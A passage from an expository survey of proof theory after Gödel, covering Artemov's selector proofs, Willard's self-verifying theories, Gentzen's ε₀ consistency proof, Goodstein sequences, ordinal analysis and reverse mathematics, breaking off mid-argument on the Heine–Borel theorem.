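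The mathematician Anton Freund argued similarly in the 2019 thread that the unprovable sentence need not express consistency, as long as it is a universal arithmetical statement that the stronger theory proves and the weaker one does not. By contrast, the University of Birmingham's *Hilbert's Programme* holds that only the second theorem, not the first, damages the program.

Kripke shows that Hilbert's epsilon-substitution method leads to a similar limit without a specially constructed Gödel sentence. Suppose PA proves "for every x there is a y with A(x, y)", where A can be checked by calculation. If the method worked, it would find, for any number m, a number n such that PA proves A(m, n). The claim that this always succeeds is itself of the form "for every x there is a y". Kripke takes the special case in which m is the code of the proof we started from:

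K is the statement that for every x there is a y such that, if x codes a proof of a statement "for every x there is a y with A(x, y)", then y codes a proof of A(x, n) for some n.

Suppose PA is 1-consistent, so it proves no false existence claims about checkable properties. Suppose also that PA proves K, and let p be the code of a proof.

1. K has the form it describes, so we can apply it to its own proof p. Since PA is 1-consistent, some number codes a proof of an instance of K with x = p. Let q be the smallest such number.
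2. The last line of the proof coded by q has some particular number n in place of y. This line is true, and p does code a proof of K. So n also codes a proof of an instance of K with x = p.
3. The numeral for n occurs in the proof coded by q, so n is smaller than q.
4. But q was the smallest such number. This is a contradiction, so PA does not prove K.

Kripke, too, assumes step 2 of the standard argument, that PA can formalize the method. He also uses coding of proofs by numbers, which Hilbert's school did not have in the 1920s. His argument shows that the method Hilbert proposed would have required PA to prove a statement it cannot prove. It does not rule out every possible consistency proof.

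### Willard's theories that assert their own consistency

A theory can also avoid the second theorem by being too weak for it. Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, studied such theories from 1993 on. He used the diagonal lemma to add an axiom stating that there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms and this axiom itself. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, because the resulting theory proves its own consistency and is strong enough for the second theorem to apply.

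Willard therefore gave up the axiom that any two numbers have a product. His theories can still express that x times y equals z, but they do not prove that such a z always exists. This limits how quickly they can prove that large numbers exist. Squaring 2 a hundred times in succession gives 2^(2^100), whereas doubling 1 a hundred times gives only 2^100. Gödel's argument involves building long proofs from shorter ones, and a theory without the multiplication axiom may be unable to prove that the longer proofs have codes.

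Willard also had to restrict the rules of proof. Building on work by Pavel Pudlák and others, Robert Solovay showed that such a theory becomes inconsistent if it allows modus ponens and proves that every number has a successor. Many of Willard's theories therefore use semantic tableaux, which prove a sentence by breaking down its negation until every case contains a contradiction. In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Willard (2020) shows that the theories with addition become inconsistent if proofs may use every sentence "A or not A" as an axiom. The tableau rules already prove these sentences, but having them as axioms makes some proofs much shorter.

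Despite these restrictions, such theories can prove versions of all of PA's universal arithmetical theorems. But they do not give Hilbert what he wanted, because their own consistency is an axiom. An inconsistent theory could also have an axiom stating its own consistency, so we have to rely on Willard's proof, outside the theory, that adding the axiom does not make the theory inconsistent.

### Artemov's selector proofs

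Since 2019 the logician Sergei Artemov has argued that step 3 is wrong, and that PA can prove its own consistency as Hilbert understood it. His *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) treats consistency as an infinite series of sentences C(0), C(1), C(2), ..., where C(n) states that n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these by calculation. Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)", and it is stronger. In some structures that satisfy the axioms of PA, every C(n) is true for the ordinary numbers n, but Con(PA) is false because an additional "infinite" element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), Artemov concludes that logicians gave up on Hilbert's program too early.

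Proving each C(n) separately would not be enough, because nobody can write out infinitely many proofs. A selector proof therefore has two parts:

- a selector, which is a computable procedure that takes any number n and produces a PA-proof of C(n);
- a verifier, which is a single PA-proof that the selector works for every number.

Mathematicians already reason this way. No single sentence of PA states that every formula X implies not-not-X, but there is a recipe for proving "X implies not-not-X" for any given X, and we can see that the recipe always works.

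Artemov's 2026 survey, *Provability of Consistency*, describes the selector for consistency as follows. Given a PA-proof D:

1. Find a number n that limits how complex the formulas in D are, measured roughly by how often "for all" and "there is" alternate in them.
2. Write down a formula that defines truth for formulas up to that complexity. PA has such a formula for each n, but none that works for all formulas at once.
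3. Prove that the axioms in D are true according to this definition, and that the rules of inference lead only from true formulas to true ones.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true according to the definition, conclude that D does not prove it.

PA proves that this procedure works for every D, but the results don't combine into a PA proof of Con(PA), because the truth definition changes from one D to another.

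Artemov gets from "the selector's output is a proof of C(n)" to C(n) itself by explicit reflection, which says that for any particular text t and sentence A, PA proves "if t is a proof of A, then A". If t is a proof of A, then PA proves A, and the conditional follows. If t is not a proof of A, then PA proves this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. Gödel observed this in a 1938 lecture first published in 1995. The argument depends on having a particular text to check, so it doesn't show that PA proves "if there is a proof of A, then A". Explicit reflection also implies that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

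A selector proof is compact if all the proofs that its selector produces use axioms from one finite part of PA. Elijah Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, showed that PA has a compact selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when it proves "for every x, F(x)". A compact selector proof gives a proof of the universal statement because PA can prove that a finite part of itself proves only true sentences of any given form. So the second theorem rules out compact selector proofs of consistency. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, takes this as an exact account of which consistency proofs Gödel excluded. His own selector is not compact, because more complex formulas in D require stronger induction axioms.

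Some of this was known in the 1980s, when Pudlák studied sentences stating that no proof of a contradiction in PA has length at most m. He found that PA has proofs of these sentences whose length grows only polynomially with m. Grobner acknowledges that this result already contains the core of the selector idea. He extends Artemov's construction to every theory for which some procedure produces, for each finite part of the theory, a proof in the theory that this part is consistent. Such theories include PA and set theory. Grobner's selector finds the finitely many axioms used in a given derivation and takes the theory's proof that they are consistent.

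### What if the theory is inconsistent?

A consistency proof should give us a reason to believe that a theory is consistent, but selector proofs exist even for theories that prove their own inconsistency. Let U be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent"; U is consistent if PA is. Grobner's theorem applies to U, so U has a selector proof of its own consistency. U therefore proves both that some number c codes a U-proof of 0 = 1 and that the selector, given c, produces a U-proof that c does not code such a proof.

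Artemov could answer that the selector gives the correct result for U, since no actual derivation in U ends in 0 = 1 and the false statement comes from the added axiom. But someone who accepted U could not use the selector proof to settle whether U is consistent, because U also proves that it is inconsistent. The formal definition does not even exclude PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1, which proves everything, including that any selector works.

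Artemov describes a selector that shows the problem. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out that check as a proof of C(n). If so, it copies the proof of 0 = 1 and derives C(n) from the contradiction. PA proves that this selector always works, but Artemov calls its output in the second case a "fake proof". He requires that a selector also correspond to a genuine informal argument for consistency. In his survey, he defends this requirement by pointing out that supporters of Con(PA) also use informal judgment when they reject Rosser's sentence. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks the formalism alone settles the matter, but it leaves open whether Artemov's own selector is more reliable than the one that produces fake proofs.

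The version in his 2024 paper is not. One of its steps proves the conjunction of all the lines in D, and the obvious way to do this is to repeat D. If D ended in 0 = 1, the selector's output would itself contain a proof of 0 = 1, as in the fake case. The version in the survey does better, because it explains why a derivation from true axioms cannot end in a falsehood. But to prove that an axiom is true under the partial truth definition, PA uses that axiom or other induction axioms. If PA's axioms contradicted one another, these proofs would still be valid in PA, and the selector would still produce a PA-proof that D does not end in 0 = 1, even when it does.

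Gadsby gives a criterion that explains why. When F can be checked by calculation, a theory T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then F(x) for every x". For one direction, suppose T proves this conditional. Then either F(x) is true, and a calculation proves it, or T is inconsistent and proves F(x) anyway. It follows that T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). When W is T itself, this becomes Con(T) → Con(T), which every theory proves. Gadsby notes that the selectors obtained this way are not genuine in Artemov's sense, but the mere existence of a selector proof is still no evidence that T is consistent.

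### Did Hilbert need more than this?

Freund mainly objected that Hilbert wanted to use consistency to show that universal arithmetical theorems are true, and that Artemov's series of sentences is too weak for this. Inside PA, a counterexample to such a theorem might be one of the "infinite" elements, and the sentences C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on give no information about those. Artemov replied that Freund's post was "mathematically correct, but not quite relevant", because Hilbert had asked only about actual derivations, before anyone had translated consistency into arithmetic. But in his 1927 answer to Weyl, Hilbert had already used consistency to guarantee that universal theorems are true.

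The 2026 survey tries to recover this guarantee. A counterexample to a universal theorem of PA would, by the argument in that answer, yield a particular PA-proof k of 0 = 1. The selector produces a PA-proof that k is not a proof of 0 = 1, so the survey concludes that there is no such k. But this conclusion assumes that what PA proves about k is true. If k existed, PA would be inconsistent and would prove false statements too.

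Freund also objected that Hilbert wanted to justify strong theories by weaker ones. A theory far weaker than PA is enough to verify Artemov's selector, but the proofs that the selector produces use PA's full induction, so they cannot reassure anyone who doubts PA. The survey concedes that a proof in PA that set theory is consistent remains out of reach. Gadsby's criterion also rules out a selector proof of PA's consistency in PRA (in a version with quantifiers). Such a proof would require PRA to prove Con(PRA) → Con(PA). PA would then prove this implication too, and since PA proves Con(PRA), it would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem excludes. So if PRA formalizes all finitary reasoning, PA has no finitary consistency proof even in Artemov's sense.

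## How did Gentzen prove arithmetic consistent after Gödel?

By the second theorem, any consistency proof for PA has to use a principle that PA does not prove. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen published a proof that needs only one such principle, that every descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ is finite. The rest of the proof is elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols.

Gentzen first showed, in 1932–33 and independently of Gödel, that PA can be translated into intuitionistic arithmetic, which has the same axioms but does not allow excluded middle. The translation turns "A or B" into "not both not-A and not-B", and "some x has A" into "not every x lacks A". If PA proves a contradiction, so does intuitionistic arithmetic. Rejecting excluded middle, as Brouwer did, therefore makes arithmetic no safer, although Hilbert had thought that indirect proofs of existence were the part that needed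 securing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*, Gentzen had a consistency proof by December 1934. Bernays and Gödel discussed a later version while crossing the Atlantic in September 1935, and wrongly suspected that it assumed a theorem of intuitionistic mathematics. Gentzen rewrote the proof using ordinals and gave a clearer version in 1938.

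### Ordinals below ε₀

The ordinals begin with the finite numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω + ω, or ω·2, and later ω·3 and ω·4. The first ordinal after every ω·n with n finite is ω², and ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω) come much later. The first ordinal after every finite tower of ω's is ε₀, which is also the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α = α.

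Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation, as a sum of powers of ω with the largest first. An example is ω^(ω+1) + ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. The exponents are smaller ordinals in the same notation. To compare two ordinals, we look at the first place where they differ, so ω²·2 + ω·5 + 900 is smaller than ω²·2 + ω·6. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, stresses that this does not involve infinite sets, and shows that nested brackets are enough to write the ordinals down. In round brackets, his notation looks like this:

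| Ordinal | In brackets |
|---|---|
| 0 | |
| 1 | (()) |
| 2 | (()()) |
| ω | ((())) |
| ω + 1 | ((())()) |
| ω·2 | ((())(())) |
| ω² | ((()())) |
| ω^ω | (((()))) |

Infinitely many ordinals lie below ω, but every descending sequence from ω is finite. The first step down leads to some finite number, such as 1,000, and at most 1,000 steps can follow.

The ordinals below ω² have the form ω·a + b. A descending series might begin ω·2 + 1, ω·2, ω + 11, ω + 10. Zach explains why any such series ends. While a stays the same, b has to fall, and it can do so only finitely many times before a has to fall. When a falls, b may jump to any number, as it does here from 0 to 11, but a can also fall only finitely many times. Below ω³ the same argument works with three numbers, and for ε₀ the proof uses induction on the height of the towers.

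### Proofs without cuts

For the 1938 version, Gentzen used the sequent calculus, a system of logic from his doctoral thesis. A sequent has the form A₁, …, Aₙ ⇒ B₁, …, Bₘ and means that if all the formulas on the left hold, then at least one on the right holds. Either side may be empty. If both are, the sequent means that a formula in an empty list holds, which is impossible, so a proof of the empty sequent is a proof of a contradiction.

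Every proof in pure logic starts from sequents of the form A ⇒ A. Each logical sign has rules for introducing it on the left and on the right. For "and", writing Γ and Δ for any lists of formulas, two of the rules are:

- From Γ ⇒ A and Γ ⇒ B, infer Γ ⇒ A ∧ B.
- From A, Δ ⇒ C, infer A ∧ B, Δ ⇒ C.

These rules only build formulas up. Any formula in a premise is still there in the conclusion, either unchanged or as part of a larger formula. (An instance F(5) counts as part of "for all x, F(x)".)

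The cut rule is the exception. From Γ ⇒ A and A, Δ ⇒ C, it lets us infer Γ, Δ ⇒ C, and the formula A disappears. This corresponds to using a lemma. For example, from "n is divisible by 4 ⇒ n is even" and "n is even ⇒ n² is even", a cut gives "n is divisible by 4 ⇒ n² is even".

Gentzen proved that every sequent with a proof in pure logic also has a proof without cuts. The main idea is to replace a cut on a complicated formula with cuts on its parts. Suppose the two rules above have just introduced A ∧ B on the right of one sequent and on the left of another, and a cut then removes it. We can instead apply the cut to Γ ⇒ A and A, Δ ⇒ C. This gives the same conclusion, but the cut is now on the simpler formula A.

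It follows that pure logic is consistent. If the empty sequent had a proof, it would have one without cuts. Every formula in that proof would be part of a formula in the last line, which has none, so the proof could contain no formulas at all. But proofs start from sequents A ⇒ A, which do contain formulas. *On consistency and existence in mathematics* (2020) notes that a fragment of PRA is enough for this argument, and treats it as a model of what Hilbert had hoped to do for analysis.

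Removing cuts can make a proof enormously longer. *The art of ordinal analysis* (Rathjen, 2006) gives a bound under which a proof of height 10 whose cut formulas have length at most 3 may grow to height 4^(4^(4^10)).

### Gentzen's reduction of a supposed contradiction

In the sequent calculus, induction becomes a rule that lets us infer A(0) ⇒ A(t), for any term t, from A(x) ⇒ A(x + 1). The formula A can have any complexity, and in general we cannot remove a cut that uses the result of an induction. Rathjen calls axioms "poisonous" to cut elimination. Gentzen therefore dealt only with supposed proofs of the empty sequent, rather than trying to remove the cuts from every proof in PA.

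1. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA. The ordinal depends on the inductions and cuts in the derivation and on how complex their formulas are.
2. He gave a procedure that turns any derivation D of the empty sequent into another derivation of the empty sequent, R(D).
3. He showed that the ordinal of R(D) is always smaller than the ordinal of D.
4. If PA were inconsistent, some D would derive the empty sequent. The ordinals of D, R(D), R(R(D)) and so on would then descend forever.
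5. Every descending series of ordinals is finite, so there is no such D, and PA is consistent.

One kind of reduction removes an induction. Suppose an induction leads from A(x) ⇒ A(x + 1) to A(0) ⇒ A(3). We can replace it with three copies of the derivation of its premise, which end in A(0) ⇒ A(1), A(1) ⇒ A(2) and A(2) ⇒ A(3), and join them by two cuts. The new derivation may be longer, but its ordinal is smaller, because Gentzen gave an induction a larger ordinal than any finite chain of cuts that could replace it, however large the number in place of 3. Another kind of reduction replaces a cut with cuts on simpler formulas.

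In 1951 Kurt Schütte found a version of Gentzen's proof that makes it easier to see why the limit is ε₀. He replaced induction with a rule that has infinitely many premises: from F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, infer "for all x, F(x)". A proof in PA then becomes an infinite tree whose height is an ordinal such as ω + 2. One can remove all the cuts from this tree in stages. Each stage lowers the maximum complexity of the cut formulas by one and raises the height from α to at most ω^α. After two stages, a height of ω + 2 becomes at most ω^(ω^(ω+2)). Any proof in PA needs only finitely many stages, so the height stays below ε₀.

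Chow, following William Tait, explains the idea behind the proof as a game. The board holds a finite set of sentences, and you win if one of them is a true statement about particular numbers. If you point to "A or B" or "some x has A", you add one part or instance of it to the board. If you point to "A and B" or "all x have A", your opponent replaces it with a part or an instance of their choice.

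Suppose the board holds "some x has P, or all x lack P", where P is checkable. You add both halves and point to "all x lack P". Your opponent must name a number, say 7. If 7 lacks P, you have won. If 7 has P, you go back to "some x has P" and choose 7. So you can win without knowing in advance which half is true. Gentzen's proof gives a winning strategy for every theorem of PA, and there is none for 0 = 1. The proof uses strategies in place of the notion of truth, which someone who doubts infinite totalities might not accept. Gentzen uses ordinals to show that the game always ends.

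### What is finitary in the proof

The ordinals in the proof are finite expressions. The rules for comparing them, the assignment of ordinals to derivations and the reduction R are all primitive recursive, and a finitary argument shows that R lowers the ordinal. As Rathjen (2014) explains in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, PRA therefore proves that if no primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever, then PA is consistent. The proof goes beyond PRA only in assuming that no such sequence exists.

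Hilbert's school had no clear position on that claim. Ackermann's dissertation used induction up to ω^(ω^ω), and Hilbert had praised its methods as finite. But in September 1943 Bernays warned the British mathematician Reuben Goodstein that "methodological difficulties" already arise at that ordinal. Gentzen argued that the induction he needed was more complicated than ordinary finitary induction but not different in kind.

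In a 1943 paper, Gentzen showed that ε₀ is the exact limit of the transfinite induction PA can prove. A property is progressive if an ordinal has it whenever all smaller ordinals do. Induction up to α is the principle that every progressive property holds of all ordinals below α. For every α below ε₀, PA proves this principle for each property it can express, but it does not do so for ε₀ itself.

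For the positive half, we can extend induction from α to ω^α by using a more complicated property. Given a property A, let A\*(x) mean that for every β, if A holds of all ordinals below β, it holds of all ordinals below β + ω^x. If A is progressive, so is A\*. Induction up to α for A\* then gives induction up to ω^α for A. Since A\* has more quantifiers than A, each additional level of the tower requires induction for a more complex formula. PA has induction for every formula, so it can prove transfinite induction up to any particular level. But no single formula is enough for every level, and a PA proof can use only finitely many induction axioms.

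Gödel's second theorem implies that PA cannot prove induction up to ε₀, because if it could, it could also prove its own consistency. Gentzen also proved this directly, without coding provability or constructing a self-referential sentence. He assigned ordinals below ε₀ to the derivations of an extended version of PA and showed that a derivation of induction up to α has an ordinal at least as large as α, so no derivation can establish induction up to ε₀. This was a second proof that PA is incomplete, and mathematicians already used the unprovable principle for other purposes.

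### Goodstein sequences

Goodstein found a way to turn descending ordinals into sequences of ordinary numbers. We start by writing a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, so that 266 becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. We then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in the same way in base 3, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and continue. Replacing the base with ω at any stage gives an ordinal below ε₀.

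| Base | Starting from 3 | Ordinal | Starting from 4 | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 = 2 + 1 | ω + 1 | 4 = 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 3 | ω | 26 = 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 41 = 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 60 = 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 83 = 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 109 = 7²·2 + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore decrease at every step, even while the numbers grow. Since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. The sequence that starts at 3 gets there in five steps, but the one that starts at 4 takes 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits. If a sequence starts at 266, its next three terms are roughly 10^38, 10^616 and 10^10,000.

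Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, showed that PA does not prove that every one of these sequences reaches 0. PA does prove it for each particular starting number. In principle, calculating the sequence until it reaches 0 is a proof, though the calculation starting from 4 is too long for anyone to write out. A much shorter proof uses induction up to a suitable ordinal below ε₀, which PA can prove. But starting numbers with taller towers of exponents need larger ordinals, and therefore induction for more complex formulas, so these proofs do not combine into a single PA proof for all starting numbers.

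Their argument depends on how long the sequences last. If PA proves that for every m there is a k with some checkable property, then the smallest such k can grow only so fast with m. Robert Solovay and Jussi Ketonen had described these limits using the ordinals below ε₀. The length of the Goodstein sequence starting from m eventually exceeds each of these limits.

Kirby and Paris gave a second example, in which Hercules fights a hydra represented by a tree. At stage n he cuts off one head. The hydra then grows n copies of what remains of the branch that held the head, starting one segment below where the head was attached. It grows nothing if the head was attached directly to the root. Hercules wins whatever he does, because each cut lowers an ordinal assigned to the tree. PA does not prove that every computable strategy wins.

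Goodstein nearly had such a result in the 1940s. Rathjen reports that the 1942 first draft of Goodstein's paper claimed that his theorem was unprovable in number theory. Bernays pointed out that the theorem covered sequences with arbitrary increases in the base, which PA cannot express, and Goodstein removed the claim. The claim would have followed from Gentzen's work if Goodstein had limited the theorem to primitive recursive increases. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) credits Gentzen with the underlying incompleteness result and Goodstein with an equivalent in number theory, though Goodstein made little of it. The editor of a 1977 handbook, by contrast, announced that the first strictly mathematical examples had just been found.

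### Is the consistency proof circular?

A French mathematician once joked that Gentzen had proved the consistency of induction up to ω by using induction up to ε₀. *Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007) repeats the joke and gives Kreisel's reply that PA's induction applies to formulas with any number of quantifiers, whereas Gentzen used the longer induction, up to ε₀, only for statements without quantifiers. Chow adds that PRA with Gentzen's principle is neither weaker nor stronger than PA. It proves Con(PA), which PA does not, but it lacks PA's induction for complex formulas.

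The proof is therefore not circular in form, but it may still not persuade someone who doubts PA. In a 2010 lecture, Vladimir Voevodsky said he seriously suspected that PA might be inconsistent. He objected that Gentzen had treated the principle about ordinals as self-evident, although the usual kinds of induction cannot prove it. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that even a fragment of PRA was inconsistent, but he withdrew it after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao found an error.

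Chow replies to Voevodsky that Gentzen did give an argument for the principle, using an induction that is unremarkable by normal mathematical standards. If the objection is that a consistency proof must use only a weaker theory, it applies to every consistency proof for PA, not just Gentzen's. Chow concedes that one can reasonably deny the argument is finitary, but he thinks anyone who rejects the argument must also give up many routine proofs elsewhere in mathematics.

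Chow is right about what the proof assumes, but its benefit is limited too. His argument that descending series end is by induction on how deeply the brackets are nested, and the property used in the induction refers to all infinite series of ordinals. Gentzen's proof helps someone who finds this property clear, though unsure about formulas with many alternating quantifiers, but not someone who doubts all reasoning about infinite series. The French mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki similarly called the certainty of such reasoning "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician", in a passage quoted in *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021).

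Kreisel proposed looking in these proofs for mathematical results that do not depend on whether the proofs reassure anyone about consistency. In 1952 he gave one such result for PA by determining exactly which computable functions PA can prove to be defined for every number.

### Proof-theoretic ordinals

Ordinal analysis extends Gentzen's method to other theories. It assigns to a theory T a proof-theoretic ordinal, and there are two common definitions:

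- the smallest ordinal α such that finitary reasoning, together with induction up to α for checkable properties, proves that T is consistent;
- the smallest ordinal that is larger than every computable well-ordering that T can prove to be one.

For PA, both give ε₀. Stronger theories need larger ordinals, which require new notations. The solutions of ω^α = α, in increasing order, are ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Some ordinals satisfy ε_α = α, and listing these gives a new series with fixed points of its own. In 1908 Oswald Veblen showed how to continue this process through the ordinals. The first ordinal it cannot reach from smaller ones is Γ₀ (Gamma-zero). Feferman and Schütte found that Γ₀ is also the limit of predicative reasoning, which never defines a set by referring to a totality that includes that set.

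In 1950, Heinz Bachmann went further by using uncountable ordinals to name countable ones. In a later form of his system, Ω stands for the first uncountable ordinal. ψ(α) is the first ordinal that we cannot build from 0 and Ω using addition, powers of ω, and the values of ψ at already-built ordinals below α. Then ψ(0) is ε₀, ψ(1) is ε₁, and ψ(Ω^Ω) is Γ₀. The limit of ψ(Ω), ψ(Ω^Ω), ψ(Ω^(Ω^Ω)) and so on is the Bachmann–Howard ordinal.

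| Theory | What it allows | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | computable sets of numbers | ω^ω |
| PA | induction for every arithmetical formula | ε₀ |
| ATR₀ | arithmetical definitions of sets, repeated along any well-ordering | Γ₀ |
| Kripke–Platek set theory | sets, but without the set of all subsets of a set | Bachmann–Howard |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | sets defined by reference to all sets of numbers | ψ(Ω_ω) |

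RCA₀, ATR₀ and Π¹₁-CA₀ are theories of numbers and sets of numbers. The last theory's axiom, Π¹₁ comprehension, allows sets such as "all n for which F(n, Y) holds for every set Y". The set being defined is one of the sets Y, so the definition is not predicative. The notation for the theory's ordinal uses an infinite series of uncountable ordinals Ω₁, Ω₂, Ω₃, …, with limit Ω_ω. Gaisi Takeuti gave the first ordinal analysis of a theory of this kind in 1967. The notation later had an unexpected use in combinatorics, where it led Harvey Friedman to a theorem about finite trees. That theorem played a crucial part in Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's proof that in any infinite sequence of finite graphs, some graph is a minor of a later one.

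### Artificial notations

The first definition works only if we choose a sensible notation for ordinals. *Ordinal analysis* cites Rathjen's example of an ordering that is a well-ordering exactly when PA is consistent. One such ordering keeps the natural numbers in their usual order unless some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1, in which case it reverses the order of all numbers from the smallest such number on. We can compute which of any two numbers comes first.

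If PA is consistent, this ordering is the usual order of the natural numbers, whose ordinal is ω. But induction along it proves Con(PA). Let P(x) mean that no number up to x codes a proof of 0 = 1, and suppose P holds of everything before x in the new order. If P(x) were false, the order would already be reversed at x, so x + 1 would come before x. Then P(x + 1) would be true, which implies P(x), a contradiction. So P is progressive, and by induction it holds of every number. In effect, the ordering contains the statement that PA is consistent. With this notation, the ordinal of PA would be ω, which is absurd as a measure of its strength.

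Logicians avoid such cases by using only natural notations, but they have no generally accepted definition of "natural". The second definition does not depend on a choice of notation, but it distinguishes fewer theories. According to *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024), adding any true statement from a large class (the Σ¹₁ sentences) to a theory leaves its ordinal unchanged. Con(PA) belongs to that class, so PA and PA + Con(PA) both have the ordinal ε₀, although the second theory proves more. *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024) discusses a finer measure, which assigns each theory a function on ordinals from which one can recover the usual ordinal.

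### From arithmetic to analysis

Gentzen next wanted to prove the consistency of analysis, formalized as full second-order arithmetic, which has a set for every property of numbers that its language can express. He had started work on this when the army called him up in the autumn of 1939. He returned to the problem in 1943 but did not solve it.

In the mid-1990s Rathjen and Toshiyasu Arai separately analysed Π¹₂ comprehension, the next level after Π¹₁. It is far stronger, and allows sets to be defined using two alternating quantifiers over sets. To design the notations for such theories, proof theorists often start from large cardinals, infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of set theory do not prove they exist. Rathjen writes that the cardinals can be dispensed with in the end, but that the notations are very hard to understand without some such interpretation. This weakens the case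 for reading the results as reassurance, because few people could judge directly whether one of these later notations has an infinite descending series, while the argument that descending series below ω² end is easy to follow.

Arai (2023), in *An ordinal analysis of $\Pi_N$-Collection*, analysed a series of set theories that, taken together, are as strong as full second-order arithmetic. *Proofs that Modify Proofs* (2024), which describes itself as work in progress, treats second-order arithmetic directly, and mentions that Arai had recently announced an analysis by more finitary methods. Its own proof follows the plan of Schütte's proof for PA, which is to translate a proof into an infinitary system, remove the cuts, and observe that no cut-free proof ends in 0 = 1. But the paper calls its analysis only "qualitative". It proves in a strong theory that suitable ordinal bounds exist but does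 not calculate them, so it does not provide the explicit notation that Gentzen had for PA.

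## How much mathematics can still be justified by finitary means?

Ordinal analysis justifies stronger and stronger theories, but by less and less finitary means. The American logician Stephen Simpson instead kept the finitary standard fixed. In *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (1988), he accepted Tait's argument that finitary reasoning is what PRA formalizes, and asked how much ordinary mathematics we can develop in theories that are conservative over PRA for universal arithmetical statements. Every such statement that these theories prove also has a finitary proof.

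The answer depends on which axioms each theorem needs. Harvey Friedman and Simpson developed reverse mathematics to determine this.

### Reverse mathematics

Reverse mathematics studies which axioms a theorem needs by deriving axioms from theorems as well as theorems from axioms. Suppose a weak base theory does not prove a certain theorem, but does prove it with an extra axiom. If the base theory plus the theorem also proves the axiom, then no weaker axiom would have been enough. The base theory has to be weak because the equivalence is trivial in a theory that already proves both the theorem and the axiom.

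The theories used have variables for natural numbers and for sets of natural numbers. This is enough for most of analysis, since one can code a rational number as a natural number and a real number as a sequence of rationals. One cannot code arbitrary sets of real numbers this way, so the theorems of algebra cover only countable structures.

The base theory, RCA₀, guarantees a set only if a machine could compute it from sets already given. Its induction covers properties of the form "there is a y with A(x, y)", where A is checkable. Four stronger theories guarantee more sets. Most theorems that logicians examined early on are either provable in RCA₀ or equivalent to the main axiom of one of these four.

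| Theory | Sets it provides | Provable in it (RCA₀) or equivalent to its axiom |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | those computable from given sets | a continuous function that changes sign has a zero |
| WKL₀ | also a path through every infinite binary tree | Heine–Borel theorem |
| ACA₀ | those defined by quantifying over numbers | Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem: every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence |
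| ATR₀ | those obtained by repeating such definitions along a well-ordering | of any two countable well-orderings, one is at most as long as the other |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | those defined by quantifying once over all sets of numbers | every closed set of real numbers consists of a countable set and a closed set without isolated points |

### The Heine–Borel theorem and weak König's lemma

A binary tree is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every initial part of each of its strings. Weak König's lemma, the main axiom of WKL₀, is the statement that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. We can build such a path by starting with the empty string and repeatedly adding a digit so that infinitely many strings in the tree begin with the result, but no algorithm can determine in general which digit to add.

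Gödel's first theorem can be used to show that RCA₀ does not prove weak König's lemma. Given a list of the sentences of arithmetic, a string of length n can mark each of the first n sentences as true or false. We form a tree of these strings, keeping a string if no proof with a code up to n derives 0 = 1 from PA and the string's choices. A machine can check this, and if PA is consistent, the tree is infinite. An infinite path through it would be a complete and consistent theory containing PA, so by the first theorem no machine can compute one. The computable sets therefore satisfy RCA₀ but not weak König's lemma.

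The Heine–Borel theorem states that if open intervals I₀, I₁, I₂, … together cover all the numbers from 0 to 1, then finitely many of them already do. It follows from weak König's lemma.

1. Assign an interval to each binary string by repeated halving. The string 0 gets the numbers from 0 to 1/2, 1 gets those from 1/2 to 1, and 01 gets those from 1/4 to 1/2.
2. Put a string of length n in the tree if I₀, …, Iₙ do not cover its interval. With rational endpoints, a calculation settles this.
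3. Suppose no finite number of the Iₙ is enough. Then at every length some string is in the tree, so the tree is infinite and has an infinite path.
4. The intervals along the path close in on a number x, which lies in some Iₖ. Far enough along the path, the intervals fit inside Iₖ, so their strings are not in the tree. This is a contradiction.

For the reverse direction, we assume the Heine–Borel theorem and show that any binary tree T without an infinite path is finite.

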